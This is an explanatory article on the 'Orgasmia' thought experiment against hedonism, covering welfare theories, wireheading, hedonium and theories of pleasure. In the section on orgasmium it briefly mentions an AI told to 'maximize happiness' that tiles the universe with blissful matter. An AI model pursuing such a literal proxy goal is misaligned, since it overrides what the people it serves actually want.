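# Orgasmia and wireheading: the objection that constant happiness can leave people without what they want

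## A world of constant happiness and unchanged wants

Orgasmia is an imagined world in which everyone feels happy all the time, whatever happens, but still wants the same things as before. It is a thought experiment in ethics directed against hedonism, the family of views on which only pleasure is good in itself. People in Orgasmia who care about anything besides feeling good never get it. If that makes Orgasmia a bad world, or a bad place to live, then something other than pleasure must matter, because everyone there always has pleasure.

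Suppose one man in Orgasmia wants only to feel good. He took up gardening because it pleased him, and he would have dropped it as soon as something else pleased him more. Now he feels equally wonderful whether his seedlings come up or a frost kills them, so he has everything he ever wanted.

His neighbour is a mathematician who wants a certain theorem to be proved and wants to be the one who proves it. She enjoys mathematics, but she doesn't want the proof for the sake of enjoyment. She works on the theorem for thirty years and dies without proving it. She feels superb every evening, even when she discovers a gap in her main lemma, and she would have felt no better if she had finished the proof.

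A mother in Orgasmia wants her daughter, who has a wasting disease, to be well. The daughter lives there too, so she is in no distress. But by "well" her mother means healthy, able to walk to school, and likely to live for many more years, and the girl is none of these. The mother feels marvellous even though she knows this and would give a great deal to change it.

The case rests on the assumptions that people's feelings no longer depend on what happens and that their wants stay the same. They need not be deceived or inactive. Because they still want things, they can go on working, planning and calling doctors, but these efforts fail without making them unhappy.

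### Happiness, satisfaction and wanting

"Happy" has at least two meanings. Hedonic happiness is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Life satisfaction is a judgement that one's life is going well, which researchers can measure by asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The mathematician could feel happy throughout such a survey and still answer 3, explaining that she has spent her life on a problem she couldn't solve. Orgasmia guarantees only hedonic happiness. Whether its inhabitants also judge their lives to be going well depends on what they want and what they know.

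"Satisfied" is worse, because it can describe either a fact about the world or a feeling. In the sense that matters here, a person's preference is satisfied when what she wants is the case, whether or not she knows it or feels anything about it. If the daughter goes abroad for treatment and recovers, but the news never reaches home, the mother has what she wanted without ever feeling satisfied. If instead the girl stays ill and somebody forges a cheerful letter from the hospital, an ordinary mother would feel satisfied even though her preference was not. "Frustrated" has the same two meanings. A preference is frustrated when the thing wanted doesn't happen, even if nobody feels frustrated, and Orgasmia is full of preferences frustrated in this way. If satisfaction were only the feeling, everyone there would be satisfied and there would be nothing to object to.

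"Preference", "desire" and "want" can be used interchangeably here. An intrinsic preference is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is a desire for something as a means to something else. The mathematician wants the proof for its own sake and a quiet office because it helps her work. A rough test is to ask whether someone would still want the thing if it no longer led to anything further. The gardener's interest in seedlings fails this test, and since he now feels pleasure regardless, he has no reason left to garden. The problem in Orgasmia therefore concerns intrinsic preferences for things other than feeling good, and the instrumental preferences that serve them.

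People sometimes misjudge which sort of want someone else has. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock about pills that would produce the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun than the real thing that research couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky answered that in that case he would make sure never to take them. Each man was surprised by the other. Stock was treating research as a means to a feeling, as the gardener treats his seedlings, while Yudkowsky wanted the discovery itself. His refusal is a clear example of the kind of preference the mathematician has, though it doesn't show what most people want.

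### Three theories of welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It is narrower than value in general, because a life can be useful to others or admirable in itself without going well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups, which *In Defense of Happiness* lists as mental state theories, desire theories and objective list theories. They imply different answers about how well life goes for the people of Orgasmia.

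Hedonism about welfare belongs to the mental state group. Pummer (2017) defines it as the view that pleasure is the only thing non-derivatively good for individuals and pain the only thing non-derivatively bad for them. "Non-derivatively" means in itself, apart from anything it leads to. A hedonist can therefore agree that friendship and good health are good for people, but only because they bring pleasure or prevent pain. In Orgasmia they do neither, because the pleasure comes anyway. If the gardener, the mathematician and the mother feel equally good for equally long, a hedonist must conclude that their lives go equally well. According to *In Defense of Happiness*, few contemporary philosophers defend the view, and nearly all its critics appeal to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies only pleasurable experiences.

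Hedonism is hard to defend as the view that respects people's own outlook, though hedonists sometimes present it that way, in contrast with theories that tell people what is good for them. *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, Etc., criticises some hedonists for objecting that objective theories disregard individuals' views of their own good, when hedonism disregards them too. A person such as the mathematician may, after careful thought, care about truth more than happiness, and a hedonist will still insist that happiness is what is good for him.

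On a desire theory, a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her intrinsic preferences, or of some suitable subset of them, since not everything people want seems to affect how well their own lives go. I might want a stranger on a train to recover from an illness, but it is odd to think that my life goes better if he recovers years later and I never hear of it. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* explains the theory's appeal by saying that everyone wants their preferences satisfied and that the theory is democratic, ranking nobody's tastes above anyone else's. A desire theorist will say that the gardener's life goes as well as it could. The mathematician and the mother presumably want to feel good too, and they do, but they miss what they want most. How badly their lives go depends on how much the missing thing counts against the pleasure, so the theory needs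 a way to weigh the two.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Philosophy Now lists the traditional favourites: truth, beauty, honour, knowledge, pleasure, tranquillity, justice, friendship, happiness and virtue. Pummer notes that most pluralists (people who think more than one kind of thing is good for us in itself) accept that pleasure belongs on the list. They disagree with hedonists about whether anything else does. They will probably agree with the desire theorist that the mathematician is missing something, but because knowledge is good for her regardless of whether she wants it. They will also worry about the gardener, who may have no friends and understand very little, and who doesn't mind. Objective list theorists still have difficulty explaining why an item belongs on the list and how much it weighs against the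 rest, and Philosophy Now treats attempts at ranking as hopeless.

The Orgasmia objection appeals to what people want, so it fits best with a desire theory of well-being. Someone who holds an objective list theory can also accept its conclusion.

### From one life to a whole world

Hedonism about welfare is a claim about what is good for a single person. It doesn't settle how to compare outcomes that affect many people, and it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Hedonistic utilitarianism goes further. On that view the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure minus displeasure, summed over all beings. If $h_i(t)$ is how pleasant the experience of being $i$ is at time $t$, with negative numbers for unpleasant experience, the value of an outcome is

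$$V = \sum_i \int h_i(t)\,dt.$$

The formula doesn't include preferences. The daughter's health counts only if it affects somebody's $h$, and in Orgasmia it doesn't. The value of the world depends on how intense the pleasure is, how long it lasts and how many beings have it, so doubling the population of Orgasmia at the same level of happiness doubles the world's value.

A person can hold the claim about welfare without the claim about outcomes. She might think that only pleasure is good for people and still think that it matters how equally they share it, or that some acts are wrong however much pleasure they produce. An objector to hedonism about welfare therefore has to show that the mother's life goes worse for her, while an objector to hedonistic utilitarianism only has to show that the world is worse, whoever it is worse for.

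Not all utilitarians measure value in pleasure. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* describes how Jeremy Bentham based his original version on happiness and suffering, while later versions moved towards the fulfilment of preferences. Economists also tend to work with preferences, partly because they can measure them through people's choices. A preference utilitarian would see Orgasmia as a world where almost every project fails.

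### Wireheading

Wireheading is producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the events that would normally cause it. The word usually refers to electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centre. *Wireheading*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, also gives a wider sense, in which wireheading is any method that directly maximises a good feeling while failing to realise what we value. The entry calls the result "counterfeit utility". This description presupposes that pleasure produced this way lacks real value, which a hedonist would deny, since hedonists think pleasure is valuable whatever its source. The narrower sense is compatible with either view.

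The science fiction writer Larry Niven gave the idea its best-known form in *Death by Ecstasy*. In the story, set in 2123, an apartment manager and a police officer in Los Angeles find an asteroid miner named Owen Jennison dead in an armchair, grinning. A cord runs from a wall socket to a black cylinder that sticks out of the top of his head. The cylinder is a droud, "a current addict's transformer". According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), Jennison starved to death over weeks, smiling the whole time. SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* records that the story first appeared in *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", and that Niven's collection *The Shape of Space* reprinted it under the new title later that year.

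Many accounts credit Niven with coining "wirehead" in this story. They may be wrong about the date, but the evidence either way is weak. In a forum thread called *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, one reader said he browsed the text and found only "current addiction", though he did find "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", a 1973 story from the same series. Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but couldn't point to the page.

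Other writers trace the name to laboratory experiments. The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* connects it with experiments that the psychologist James Olds began in 1953, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* also treats the name as shorthand for that work. In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*, David Pearce describes a thin electrode that stayed permanently in the animal's brain, and he calls the animal a "rodent wirehead". Niven's stories mention a similar rat experiment, so the idea came from the laboratory whether or not the word did.

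Wireheading is a method, and Orgasmia is a condition that people might reach by wireheading or some other method. Jennison can be a misleading example of Orgasmia, because he stopped eating and seems to have stopped caring about anything except the current, whereas the mathematician still goes to work. An objection on LessWrong is that a civilisation of wireheads, kept at maximum happiness and fed by robots, would have no art, love or scientific discovery. Orgasmia may lack all of these too, but its people still want them.

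### Orgasmium, hedonium and utilitronium

Orgasmia is a world of people, while three related words describe matter. LessWrong's *Hedonium* defines orgasmium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. The entry gives the example of an AI programmed to "maximize happiness" that simply tiles the universe with orgasmium. It is unclear who first used the word, but both "orgasmium" and "utilitronium" were in use by January 2011, when contributors to the site's wiki were discussing whether the two meant the same thing.

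Hedonium has a clearer origin. EA Forum's *Hedonium*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits it to Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*. Shulman started from computronium, meaning matter organised for computing, and gave the name "hedonium" to computronium that yields as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Its counterpart, which yields as much pain as possible, he called "dolorium". His reason for wanting such words was a point about scale. The Sun puts out vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses, efficient hardware could run copies of animal nervous systems far more cheaply than bodies do, and a designer could then strip the software down to whatever features pleasure needs. If a civilisation spread across the galaxy and spent a nontrivial share of its resources this way, the hedonistic utilitarian's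 total would come to roughly

$$V \approx H\,E_h - D\,E_d,$$

where $E_h$ and $E_d$ are the energy going into hedonium and dolorium, and $H$ and $D$ are the pleasure and pain that each unit of energy buys. Everything that happened to humans and animals would be a rounding error. Shulman's default expectation was that $H$ equals $D$, since evolution's reasons for making injury hurt so much wouldn't apply to matter that someone had designed from scratch.

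People now mostly use "orgasmium" and "hedonium" interchangeably, but the meaning of "utilitronium" is less settled. Some writers use it to mean hedonium. The EA Forum also gives a broader definition, which is whatever a utilitarian regards as the ultimate bearer of value. For a preference utilitarian, that would involve satisfied preferences. In the old wiki discussion preserved on LessWrong, one contributor took it to mean matter that maximises its creator's utility, and added that it need not be sentient. Orgasmium has to be sentient because it has to feel bliss.

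A hedonistic utilitarian would rank hedonium well above Orgasmia. A mathematician's brain uses most of its energy on things other than feeling good, and a mother's worries about her daughter add nothing to the total pleasure. Hedonium has only the mental life its pleasure requires, so it has no wants, such as proving a theorem or keeping a child safe, that could go unmet.

Orgasmia also differs from a world where people's wants have changed along with their feelings, so that the mathematician no longer cares about her theorem and the mother no longer minds that her daughter is ill. Everyone in that world might have everything they want, whereas people in Orgasmia still have their old, unmet wants.

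## The argument step by step

The objection to hedonism has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone in Orgasmia is constantly happy and wants what they wanted before.
2. Many of them have intrinsic preferences for things other than their own happiness.
3. These preferences are not satisfied.
4. It is bad for a person, in one respect, not to get what she intrinsically wants, even if she feels good.
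5. So Orgasmia is bad, in that respect, for many of the people who live there.

The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4. The mathematician wants her theorem proved for its own sake, and it stays unproved. If it is bad for her to miss something she wants for its own sake, her life in Orgasmia contains something bad for her. The inference doesn't use premise 1, but the objection would fail without it. In ordinary life, people who fail at what they care about most usually feel terrible, so a hedonist can agree that failure is bad for them and say it is bad because of that feeling. A hedonist can't explain the mathematician's case that way, because she feels superb.

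Premise 3 is true by stipulation. Constant happiness doesn't stop proofs from working or children from recovering, so we can imagine a world exactly as happy as Orgasmia in which the mathematician finds her proof and the daughter walks to school. The four premises give no reason to object to that world.

How much premise 2 has to claim depends on what the objector wants to refute. Hedonism about welfare is a claim about everyone, so one possible person for whom it is false, such as the imaginary mathematician, would refute it. A verdict on Orgasmia as a whole requires more, because it depends on how many of its people resemble the gardener and how many resemble the mathematician. They want what they wanted before, so if they began as people like us, we can learn this only from evidence about actual people.

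Different kinds of hedonism also conflict with different premises. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare Happiness Ethics*, distinguishes a theory of motivation, on which people always ultimately seek pleasure and avoid pain, from a theory of value, on which pleasure is the only good, and a theory of welfare. The theory of motivation, usually called psychological hedonism, conflicts with premise 2, because if it is true, everyone is like the gardener and Orgasmia gives them everything they ultimately want. Hedonism about welfare is compatible with premise 2 but conflicts with premise 4 and the conclusion. People have often failed to separate these views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* finds both a psychological and an ethical version in the first two sentences of Jeremy Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, and Sumner notes that many took the psychological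 theory to support the ethical one. But a hedonist about welfare can give up psychological hedonism, accept premises 1 to 3, and reject only premise 4.

### The wording of premise 4

Premise 4 comes from the desire theory of welfare. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes the simplest form of that theory, on which getting what we want is what is good in itself for us, and things go worse for us when we want something to be the case and it isn't. Premise 4 is weaker because it counts not getting what you want as one bad thing without ruling out others, so someone who thinks that pleasure, friendship and knowledge are also good for people can accept it.

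The word "intrinsically" limits the theory to desires for things for their own sake. Desire theorists usually add this restriction to avoid odd results. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She cancels her trip, and then it snows, which doesn't seem to do her any good. The restriction also means that the gardener's dead seedlings don't count against him. Heathwood isn't sure the restriction is always right, though. A father who hopes to see top marks on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, even if he wanted them only as a means to something else.

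"In one respect" separates what is bad in itself from what is bad once we include its effects. Heathwood's example is a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has become allergic to cherries. Eating it would make him ill and spoil his plans for days, so it isn't in his interest overall. But Heathwood thinks that, if we ignore the effects, eating the pie he wants so much is still good for him. Premise 4 makes the same kind of claim about missing something. If the proof would have brought the mathematician fame that she would have hated, missing it could be good for her overall and still be bad for her in one respect.

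Readers need to make the same distinction when they consider their own reaction to Orgasmia. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) raises the possibility that we think less of pleasure from drugs only because drugs tend to have bad effects on people's lives. A reader who recoils from Orgasmia because she pictures Owen Jennison starving in his armchair is reacting to an effect of wireheading, so her reaction is not evidence for premise 4.

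### "Never get what they want"

The mathematician and the mother want to feel good, as almost everyone does, and they feel good all the time, so it would be false to sum up the case by saying that they never get what they want. On some accounts of pleasure, anyone who feels pleasure must be getting something she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heathwood holds that a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants to be having it and believes that she is. If he is right, everyone who has such a pleasure has at least one want satisfied, the want for that sensation.

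Some of their other wants may be met by chance. The mathematician's brother might win a local election, as she wanted. Someone in another country might prove her theorem, which would give her only part of what she wanted, since she also wanted to prove it herself. So it is more accurate to say that people in Orgasmia who care about things besides feeling good don't get the things they care about most.

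The correction barely weakens the argument. One frustrated intrinsic preference is enough to make something bad for the mathematician, though what else goes well does affect how bad her life is. Heathwood reports that most or all desire theorists think frustration is worse the stronger the desire, so a brother's election won't make up for a frustrated desire about her life's work. They disagree more about whether it also matters how long she held the desire, which was thirty years in the case of the theorem.

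### Why the conclusion already contradicts hedonism

The conclusion is only that Orgasmia is bad for many people in one respect, but even this modest claim is incompatible with hedonism about welfare. As Fletcher explains in *The Philosophy of Well-Being*, hedonists hold that only pain is bad for you. If the mathematician never has an unpleasant feeling, hedonism implies that nothing is bad in itself for her, which contradicts the conclusion that something is.

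The objector doesn't have to say how bad it is for the mathematician to miss the proof. Suppose she feels equally superb for equally long in two worlds, but finds the proof only in the first. A hedonist must say that she fares equally well in both, but anyone who accepts premise 4 must say that she fares better in the first, because she misses something in the second and nothing makes up for it. Since her happiness is the same in both worlds, the objector doesn't have to weigh it against the missing proof.

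"Bad" may seem too strong a word for a woman who feels so well. Perhaps she only lacks something that would have been good for her. This weaker claim would still be enough against the hedonist, who also says that *only* pleasure is good for her. A proof isn't a pleasure, and in Orgasmia it isn't even a means to one.

Hedonistic utilitarianism is a claim about outcomes, so to refute it the objector must also assume that one outcome is worse than another if the only difference is that one person fares worse in it. Utilitarians cannot easily deny this, because on their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it, morality requires only that we maximise total well-being. Given that assumption, the world with the failed proof is worse than the world with the successful one, whereas hedonistic utilitarianism implies that they are equally good because they contain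 the same pleasure.

A few philosophers would object to the phrase "bad for her". G. E. Moore argued that when I call pleasure good for me, I can only mean that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good, and that "for me" adds nothing. Someone who agrees with Moore can restate premise 4 as the claim that an outcome is worse, in one respect, if somebody in it doesn't get what she intrinsically wants. The argument is then about the value of the world and doesn't need a claim about welfare.

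### Weighing happiness against satisfaction

These steps don't settle whether Orgasmia is a bad world overall, or worse than ours. The objector needs the further premise that what people miss in Orgasmia matters more than the extra happiness they get.

An invented example with three people shows how much this matters. Each person gets two scores from 0 to 10, one for happiness and one for preference satisfaction. Each then gets a second pair of scores for an ordinary world in which feelings depend on events, the mathematician proves her theorem and the daughter recovers.

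| | Happiness in Orgasmia | Satisfaction in Orgasmia | Happiness in the ordinary world | Satisfaction in the ordinary world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Mathematician | 10 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Mother | 10 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The gardener wants only to feel good, so his two scores are always the same. The mathematician and the mother score 2 rather than 0 for satisfaction in Orgasmia because they want to feel good too. If the mathematician wants everything else in her life four times as strongly as she wants pleasure, and gets none of it, the pleasure alone gives her 2 of the possible 10 points.

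Someone who counts only happiness will prefer Orgasmia, by 30 to 18. Someone who counts only satisfaction will prefer the ordinary world, by 20 to 14. Many people will think that both matter. They can give happiness a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and give satisfaction the rest, so that a person with happiness $h$ and satisfaction $s$ has welfare

$$wh + (1-w)s.$$

Whatever the weight, the gardener's welfare is 10 in Orgasmia and 6 in the ordinary world. The mathematician's is $10w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 8w$ in Orgasmia and $6w + 7(1-w) = 7 - w$ in the ordinary world, and the mother's is the same as hers. Each of the two women is therefore better off in Orgasmia only if

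$$2 + 8w > 7 - w, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

The total for all three people is $14 + 16w$ in Orgasmia and $20 - 2w$ in the ordinary world, so Orgasmia has the higher total if

$$14 + 16w > 20 - 2w, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

When the weight $w$ is between one third and five ninths, Orgasmia has the higher total even though most people are worse off there. If $w$ is 0.4, moving everyone to Orgasmia gives the gardener 4 more points, while the mathematician and the mother lose 1.4 each. The total rises from 19.2 to 20.4. A utilitarian can defend the move by saying that a large gain to one person outweighs two smaller losses. But the mathematician can accept the arithmetic and still complain that her life has become worse. Someone who compares worlds by their worst-off member would choose Orgasmia only if $w$ is above one half, because only then does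 everyone there have more than the 6 points of the gardener, who is the worst-off person in the ordinary world.

The result also depends on how many gardeners there are. Suppose that a share $p$ of the population resembles the gardener and everyone else resembles the mathematician. Each gardener gains 4 points by moving to Orgasmia, and each of the others gains $9w - 5$, which is negative for low weights. The sum favours Orgasmia if

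$$4p + (1-p)(9w - 5) > 0.$$

If one person in ten is a gardener, the weight on happiness has to be just over one half for Orgasmia to have the higher total. If more than five ninths of the population are gardeners, Orgasmia has the higher total even when happiness in itself has no weight. A preference utilitarian would then have to prefer Orgasmia too, because it gives most people everything they want. Premise 2 claims that many people want other things, but she also needs to know how many people don't.

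Heathwood gives a reason to put little weight on happiness in the mathematician's case. He finds it fairly plausible that if someone is familiar with pleasure but wants other things more, it is better for her to get those other things. The mathematician has felt superb for thirty years and still wants the proof more. But this is an intuition that hedonists will not share.

The satisfaction scores are also harder to assign than they look in the table. Heathwood describes two ways to judge a whole life by a person's desires. One is to add up all her satisfied and frustrated desires. The other is to ask which whole life she most wants to lead. The mathematician has thousands of small desires, and if enough of them are satisfied by chance, the first method could give her a respectable score. On the second, a life without the theorem would probably still rank low.

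Adding up satisfaction across people raises another difficulty. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, said that he and his wife each want the other's life to go better, even if they never find out. He asked whether they should therefore count for twice as much as single people. In Orgasmia the daughter presumably wants to be healthy, and her mother wants this for her too, so one illness lowers two scores. If ten family members wanted the daughter to be healthy, it would lower ten. A desire theorist could avoid this by counting only what people want for their own lives, but she would have to decide whether a daughter's health is part of her mother's life. If it isn't, the conclusion no longer applies to the mother, though it still applies to the mathematician.

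### What Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill supports

Yudkowsky refused the discovery pill while arguing for something like premise 2. He rejects the idea that all human desires reduce to a desire for happiness, our own or other people's, and cites Sam Harris's *The End of Faith* as a book that proceeds as if they did. He accepts that we tend to do what makes us happy, but argues that a consequence of an action needn't be the only reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he feels less pain, but his main reason may be that he wants to finish the post. To reduce all value to happiness, someone would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts in any of our decisions, which he calls a tough standard to meet. He adds that the reduction makes it hard to explain how we could care about other people for their own sake, and not just for the warm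 glow we get from helping them.

A scientist who makes a discovery normally gets joy from it too, so we can't tell from her career which of the two she wanted. The pill separates them by offering more joy and no discovery, and Yudkowsky turns it down. He also says that he wouldn't enter a convincing simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that he had done so. A hedonist can't explain this second refusal as a wish to avoid the unpleasant knowledge that his life was fake, because the second pill would spare him that knowledge.

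Yudkowsky thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and a person takes joy in it. He doesn't think discoveries matter apart from anyone's experience, just as he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. His view is more demanding than the desire theory, on which a want can be satisfied without anyone feeling anything. It would also make Orgasmia look worse. If the mathematician found her proof there, she would feel superb, but no more so than the day before. It is doubtful that she would be taking joy in the proof, so even her success might lack part of its value.

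The essay's evidence for premise 2 is one man's report of what he would choose, though *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a follow-up from 2011, adds that most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them maximal pleasure for life. The essay doesn't support premise 4, because what Yudkowsky wants is a separate question from what would be good for him. He writes mainly about where he is "trying to steer the future" and about wasting humanity's potential, rather than about his own good. People often want things that require a sacrifice. If a woman gives a kidney to a stranger because she wants to, we don't infer from her choice alone that giving it is good for her.

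Ord made this objection in the comments on the essay. He agrees with Yudkowsky that psychological hedonism is false, and says that happiness isn't his own ultimate aim. He thinks it can be good that people have other aims, since helping your lover because you love them brings more happiness than helping them to make yourself happier. But he believes that happiness is the only thing that makes a person's life go well. So in his view you can coherently fight to avoid the pill and also think that your life would go better if somebody slipped it into your drink, leaving aside the benefits that real discoveries bring to others. Ord isn't satisfied that Yudkowsky's explanation of why he wouldn't take the pill also shows why he shouldn't.

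A woman in Orgasmia who shares Ord's views might want her friends' projects to succeed for their own sake, and feel wonderful even though they all fail. If we asked her whether anything was bad for her, she would say no. Premise 4 implies that she is wrong, because it makes her welfare depend on what she wants and not on what she believes about welfare. A desire theorist can accept this. As Philosophy, Etc. points out, even someone who ties welfare to preferences has to allow that people can have false beliefs about it, since some people believe the competing theories. So neither her answer nor Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill settles whether premise 4 is true.

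## Whether people can be happy all the time and still want something else

Premise 1 is that the same people are constantly happy and still want what they wanted before. This might be contradictory if wanting is part of what pleasure is, and a contradictory case can't refute anything. If wanting and pleasure are connected only by how brains work, the mathematician might lose interest in her theorem after enough happy years. That would make Orgasmia hard to build, but we could still imagine it.

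### Pleasure as a feeling

The simplest view of pleasure makes Orgasmia easy to describe. *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble, 2013) defends this view, on which an experience is pleasant if and only if it contains a distinctive kind of feeling. This is the classic felt-quality theory, and Bramble explains elsewhere that on all such theories an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Having a feeling doesn't settle what else a person wants. The mathematician could have a faint taste of mint in her mouth for thirty years and want the proof throughout. If pleasure is a feeling, she could also feel pleasure for thirty years and still want the proof.

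The usual objection to felt-quality theories, called the heterogeneity problem, is that pleasures don't seem to have any feeling in common. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, can't find one feeling shared by relaxing in a Jacuzzi, receiving an ovation and working on a crossword. He adds that felt-quality theories don't explain why pleasure and pain are opposites, since a middle C on a piano and an F sharp on a banjo feel different without being opposites. A speaker at AAP (2026), the conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, defended felt-quality theories by arguing that the heterogeneity problem rests on a mistaken assumption, that we could isolate the feeling of pleasure from the rest of an experience as if it were one more sensation.

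If that defence works, it mostly settles whether premise 1 is coherent. Otherwise, we need another account of what people in Orgasmia have all the time.

### Pleasure as something we want to feel

On Heathwood's own account, a sensation is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having it. He arrives at an exact version by correcting simpler ones. Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't a pleasure. So she has to want the sensation for its own sake. Someone else may long for the taste of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he loved as a child, and find it far too sweet when he finally gets it. So the desire has to be present during the sensation, and it has to be about that very sensation and not just about sensations of that kind. The result is this:

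> A sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants, at that time, that very sensation to be occurring, and wants this for its own sake.

Every sensory pleasure in Orgasmia therefore comes with a satisfied intrinsic desire. Someone who feels wonderful all day has some desires satisfied all day, so nobody there is wholly frustrated.

Orgasmia isn't contradictory on Heathwood's view. He holds that pleasure requires desire, but that people can also want things without feeling pleasure, and some of what they want, such as a proof of a theorem, isn't a sensation. They can't want exactly what they wanted before, though, because each new pleasure comes with a desire for that sensation. Derek Parfit, whom Heathwood quotes, holds that pleasures are greater the more we want them. If so, a mathematician who feels superb may at every moment want her present sensations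 more than she wants the proof, so the objector can't just assume that she lacks what she wants most.

Let $d_S$ be how strongly she wants her sensations at some moment and $d_T$ how strongly she wants the theorem. A desire theorist who adds satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones would score that moment as

$$d_S - d_T \ \text{ in Orgasmia}, \qquad d_S + d_T \ \text{ in an equally happy world where she has the proof.}$$

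If her pleasure is intense enough to outweigh the missing proof, her life in Orgasmia gets a positive score. But the gap between the two worlds stays at $2d_T$ however large $d_S$ becomes. A positive score is consistent with the argument's conclusion, which is only that her life is bad in one respect.

Heathwood's theory also restricts who can live in Orgasmia. He says that a sensation is unpleasant when the person having it wants it, for its own sake, not to be occurring. So nobody there could simply want her happy feelings to stop, because they would then be unpleasant. The mother could still want hers to stop for a reason, perhaps because it seems disloyal to feel marvellous while her daughter is ill. Heathwood treats having a reason as evidence that a desire isn't intrinsic, and he says the same about someone who wants to feel pins and needles because they are interesting.

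Thomas Aquinas thought that nobody can want what she already has, and Sumner argues that desires always concern the future. If they are right, the mathematician's pleasures don't satisfy any desire, and Heathwood's theory implies that there are no sensory pleasures. Heathwood replies with the example of a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain. A neighbour supposes that he would prefer it in the garage, but the man answers that he wants it right where it is, because the rain will clean it. His claim to want the car where it already is seems literally true.

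Pallies and Dietz raise a harder objection in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*. They describe Bob, who loses his job, walks home through freezing rain, breaks a toe and cries himself to sleep after his girlfriend leaves him. If wanting an experience needn't feel like anything, someone could have experiences that feel exactly like Bob's but have the opposite attitudes to them, and that person's day would count as extremely pleasant. Pallies and Dietz think this is impossible. If it were possible, it would also make Orgasmia a poor test case, because a world where every evening felt like Bob's could count as constantly happy, and readers would recoil from it for reasons unrelated to any theorem.

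An attitude theorist can reply that the relevant kind of wanting always has a certain feel. Pallies and Dietz argue that she then has to give up the heterogeneity objection to felt-quality theories. We can avoid the dispute by stipulating in Premise 1 that life in Orgasmia feels good and that people there want the feelings they have.

### Being pleased about something

Fred Feldman separates pleasure from sensation more sharply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks pleasure is purely a propositional attitude, meaning an attitude toward something being the case, and need not involve feeling. Feldman is a hedonist, but a review of his *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that his theory places value in taking pleasure in something, not in sensory pleasures themselves. Heathwood gives an example of the attitude without the feeling.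 He is still pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series, though he feels no pleasant sensations.

On this view, people in Orgasmia need something to be pleased about. Heathwood notes that liking something, unlike wanting it, requires believing that it is so. The mathematician can't be pleased that she has proved her theorem, because she knows she hasn't. She probably couldn't be wholeheartedly pleased that it remains unproved either, given how much she wants to prove it. She could be pleased about her brother's election, but Orgasmia has to keep her happy even if he loses. The most reliable things for her to be pleased about are facts that hold whatever happens, such as the fact that she is alive or has a warm sensation in her chest. Orgasmia is still possible on Feldman's view, but it is odder, because people are delighted all day by something minor while their main projects fail. Mason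 (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything, and suggests that Feldman say the attitude itself has a feel.

In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) defines taking pleasure in something as having a pleasant experience that represents it. This doesn't require belief, so a man who enjoys daydreaming about owning a flying car takes pleasure in owning one. Something that merely causes pleasure doesn't qualify. If solar flares gave Pallies pleasant feelings through some strange chain of causes, he still wouldn't be taking pleasure in them.

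This distinction allows for two versions of Orgasmia. In one, people have a pleasant feeling that isn't about anything in their lives. In the other, people still have feelings about their work and families. The mathematician enjoys imagining the finished proof, for example, but how good she feels overall never changes. Premise 1 fits both versions because it covers only how happy people are, not what they are happy about.

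The choice matters on Pallies's theory because he thinks our attitudes make something good for us only if we are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for us only if we are disposed to take displeasure in it. In one of his examples, three violinists play at a party. Newbie expects the guests to ignore her but would love their attention. Diva takes attention for granted and hates being ignored. Paycheck only wants to be paid and doesn't much care either way. So attention is good for Newbie, being ignored is bad for Diva, and neither makes much difference to Paycheck. The three never find out whether the guests are listening, but Pallies thinks it still matters to Newbie's and Diva's welfare.

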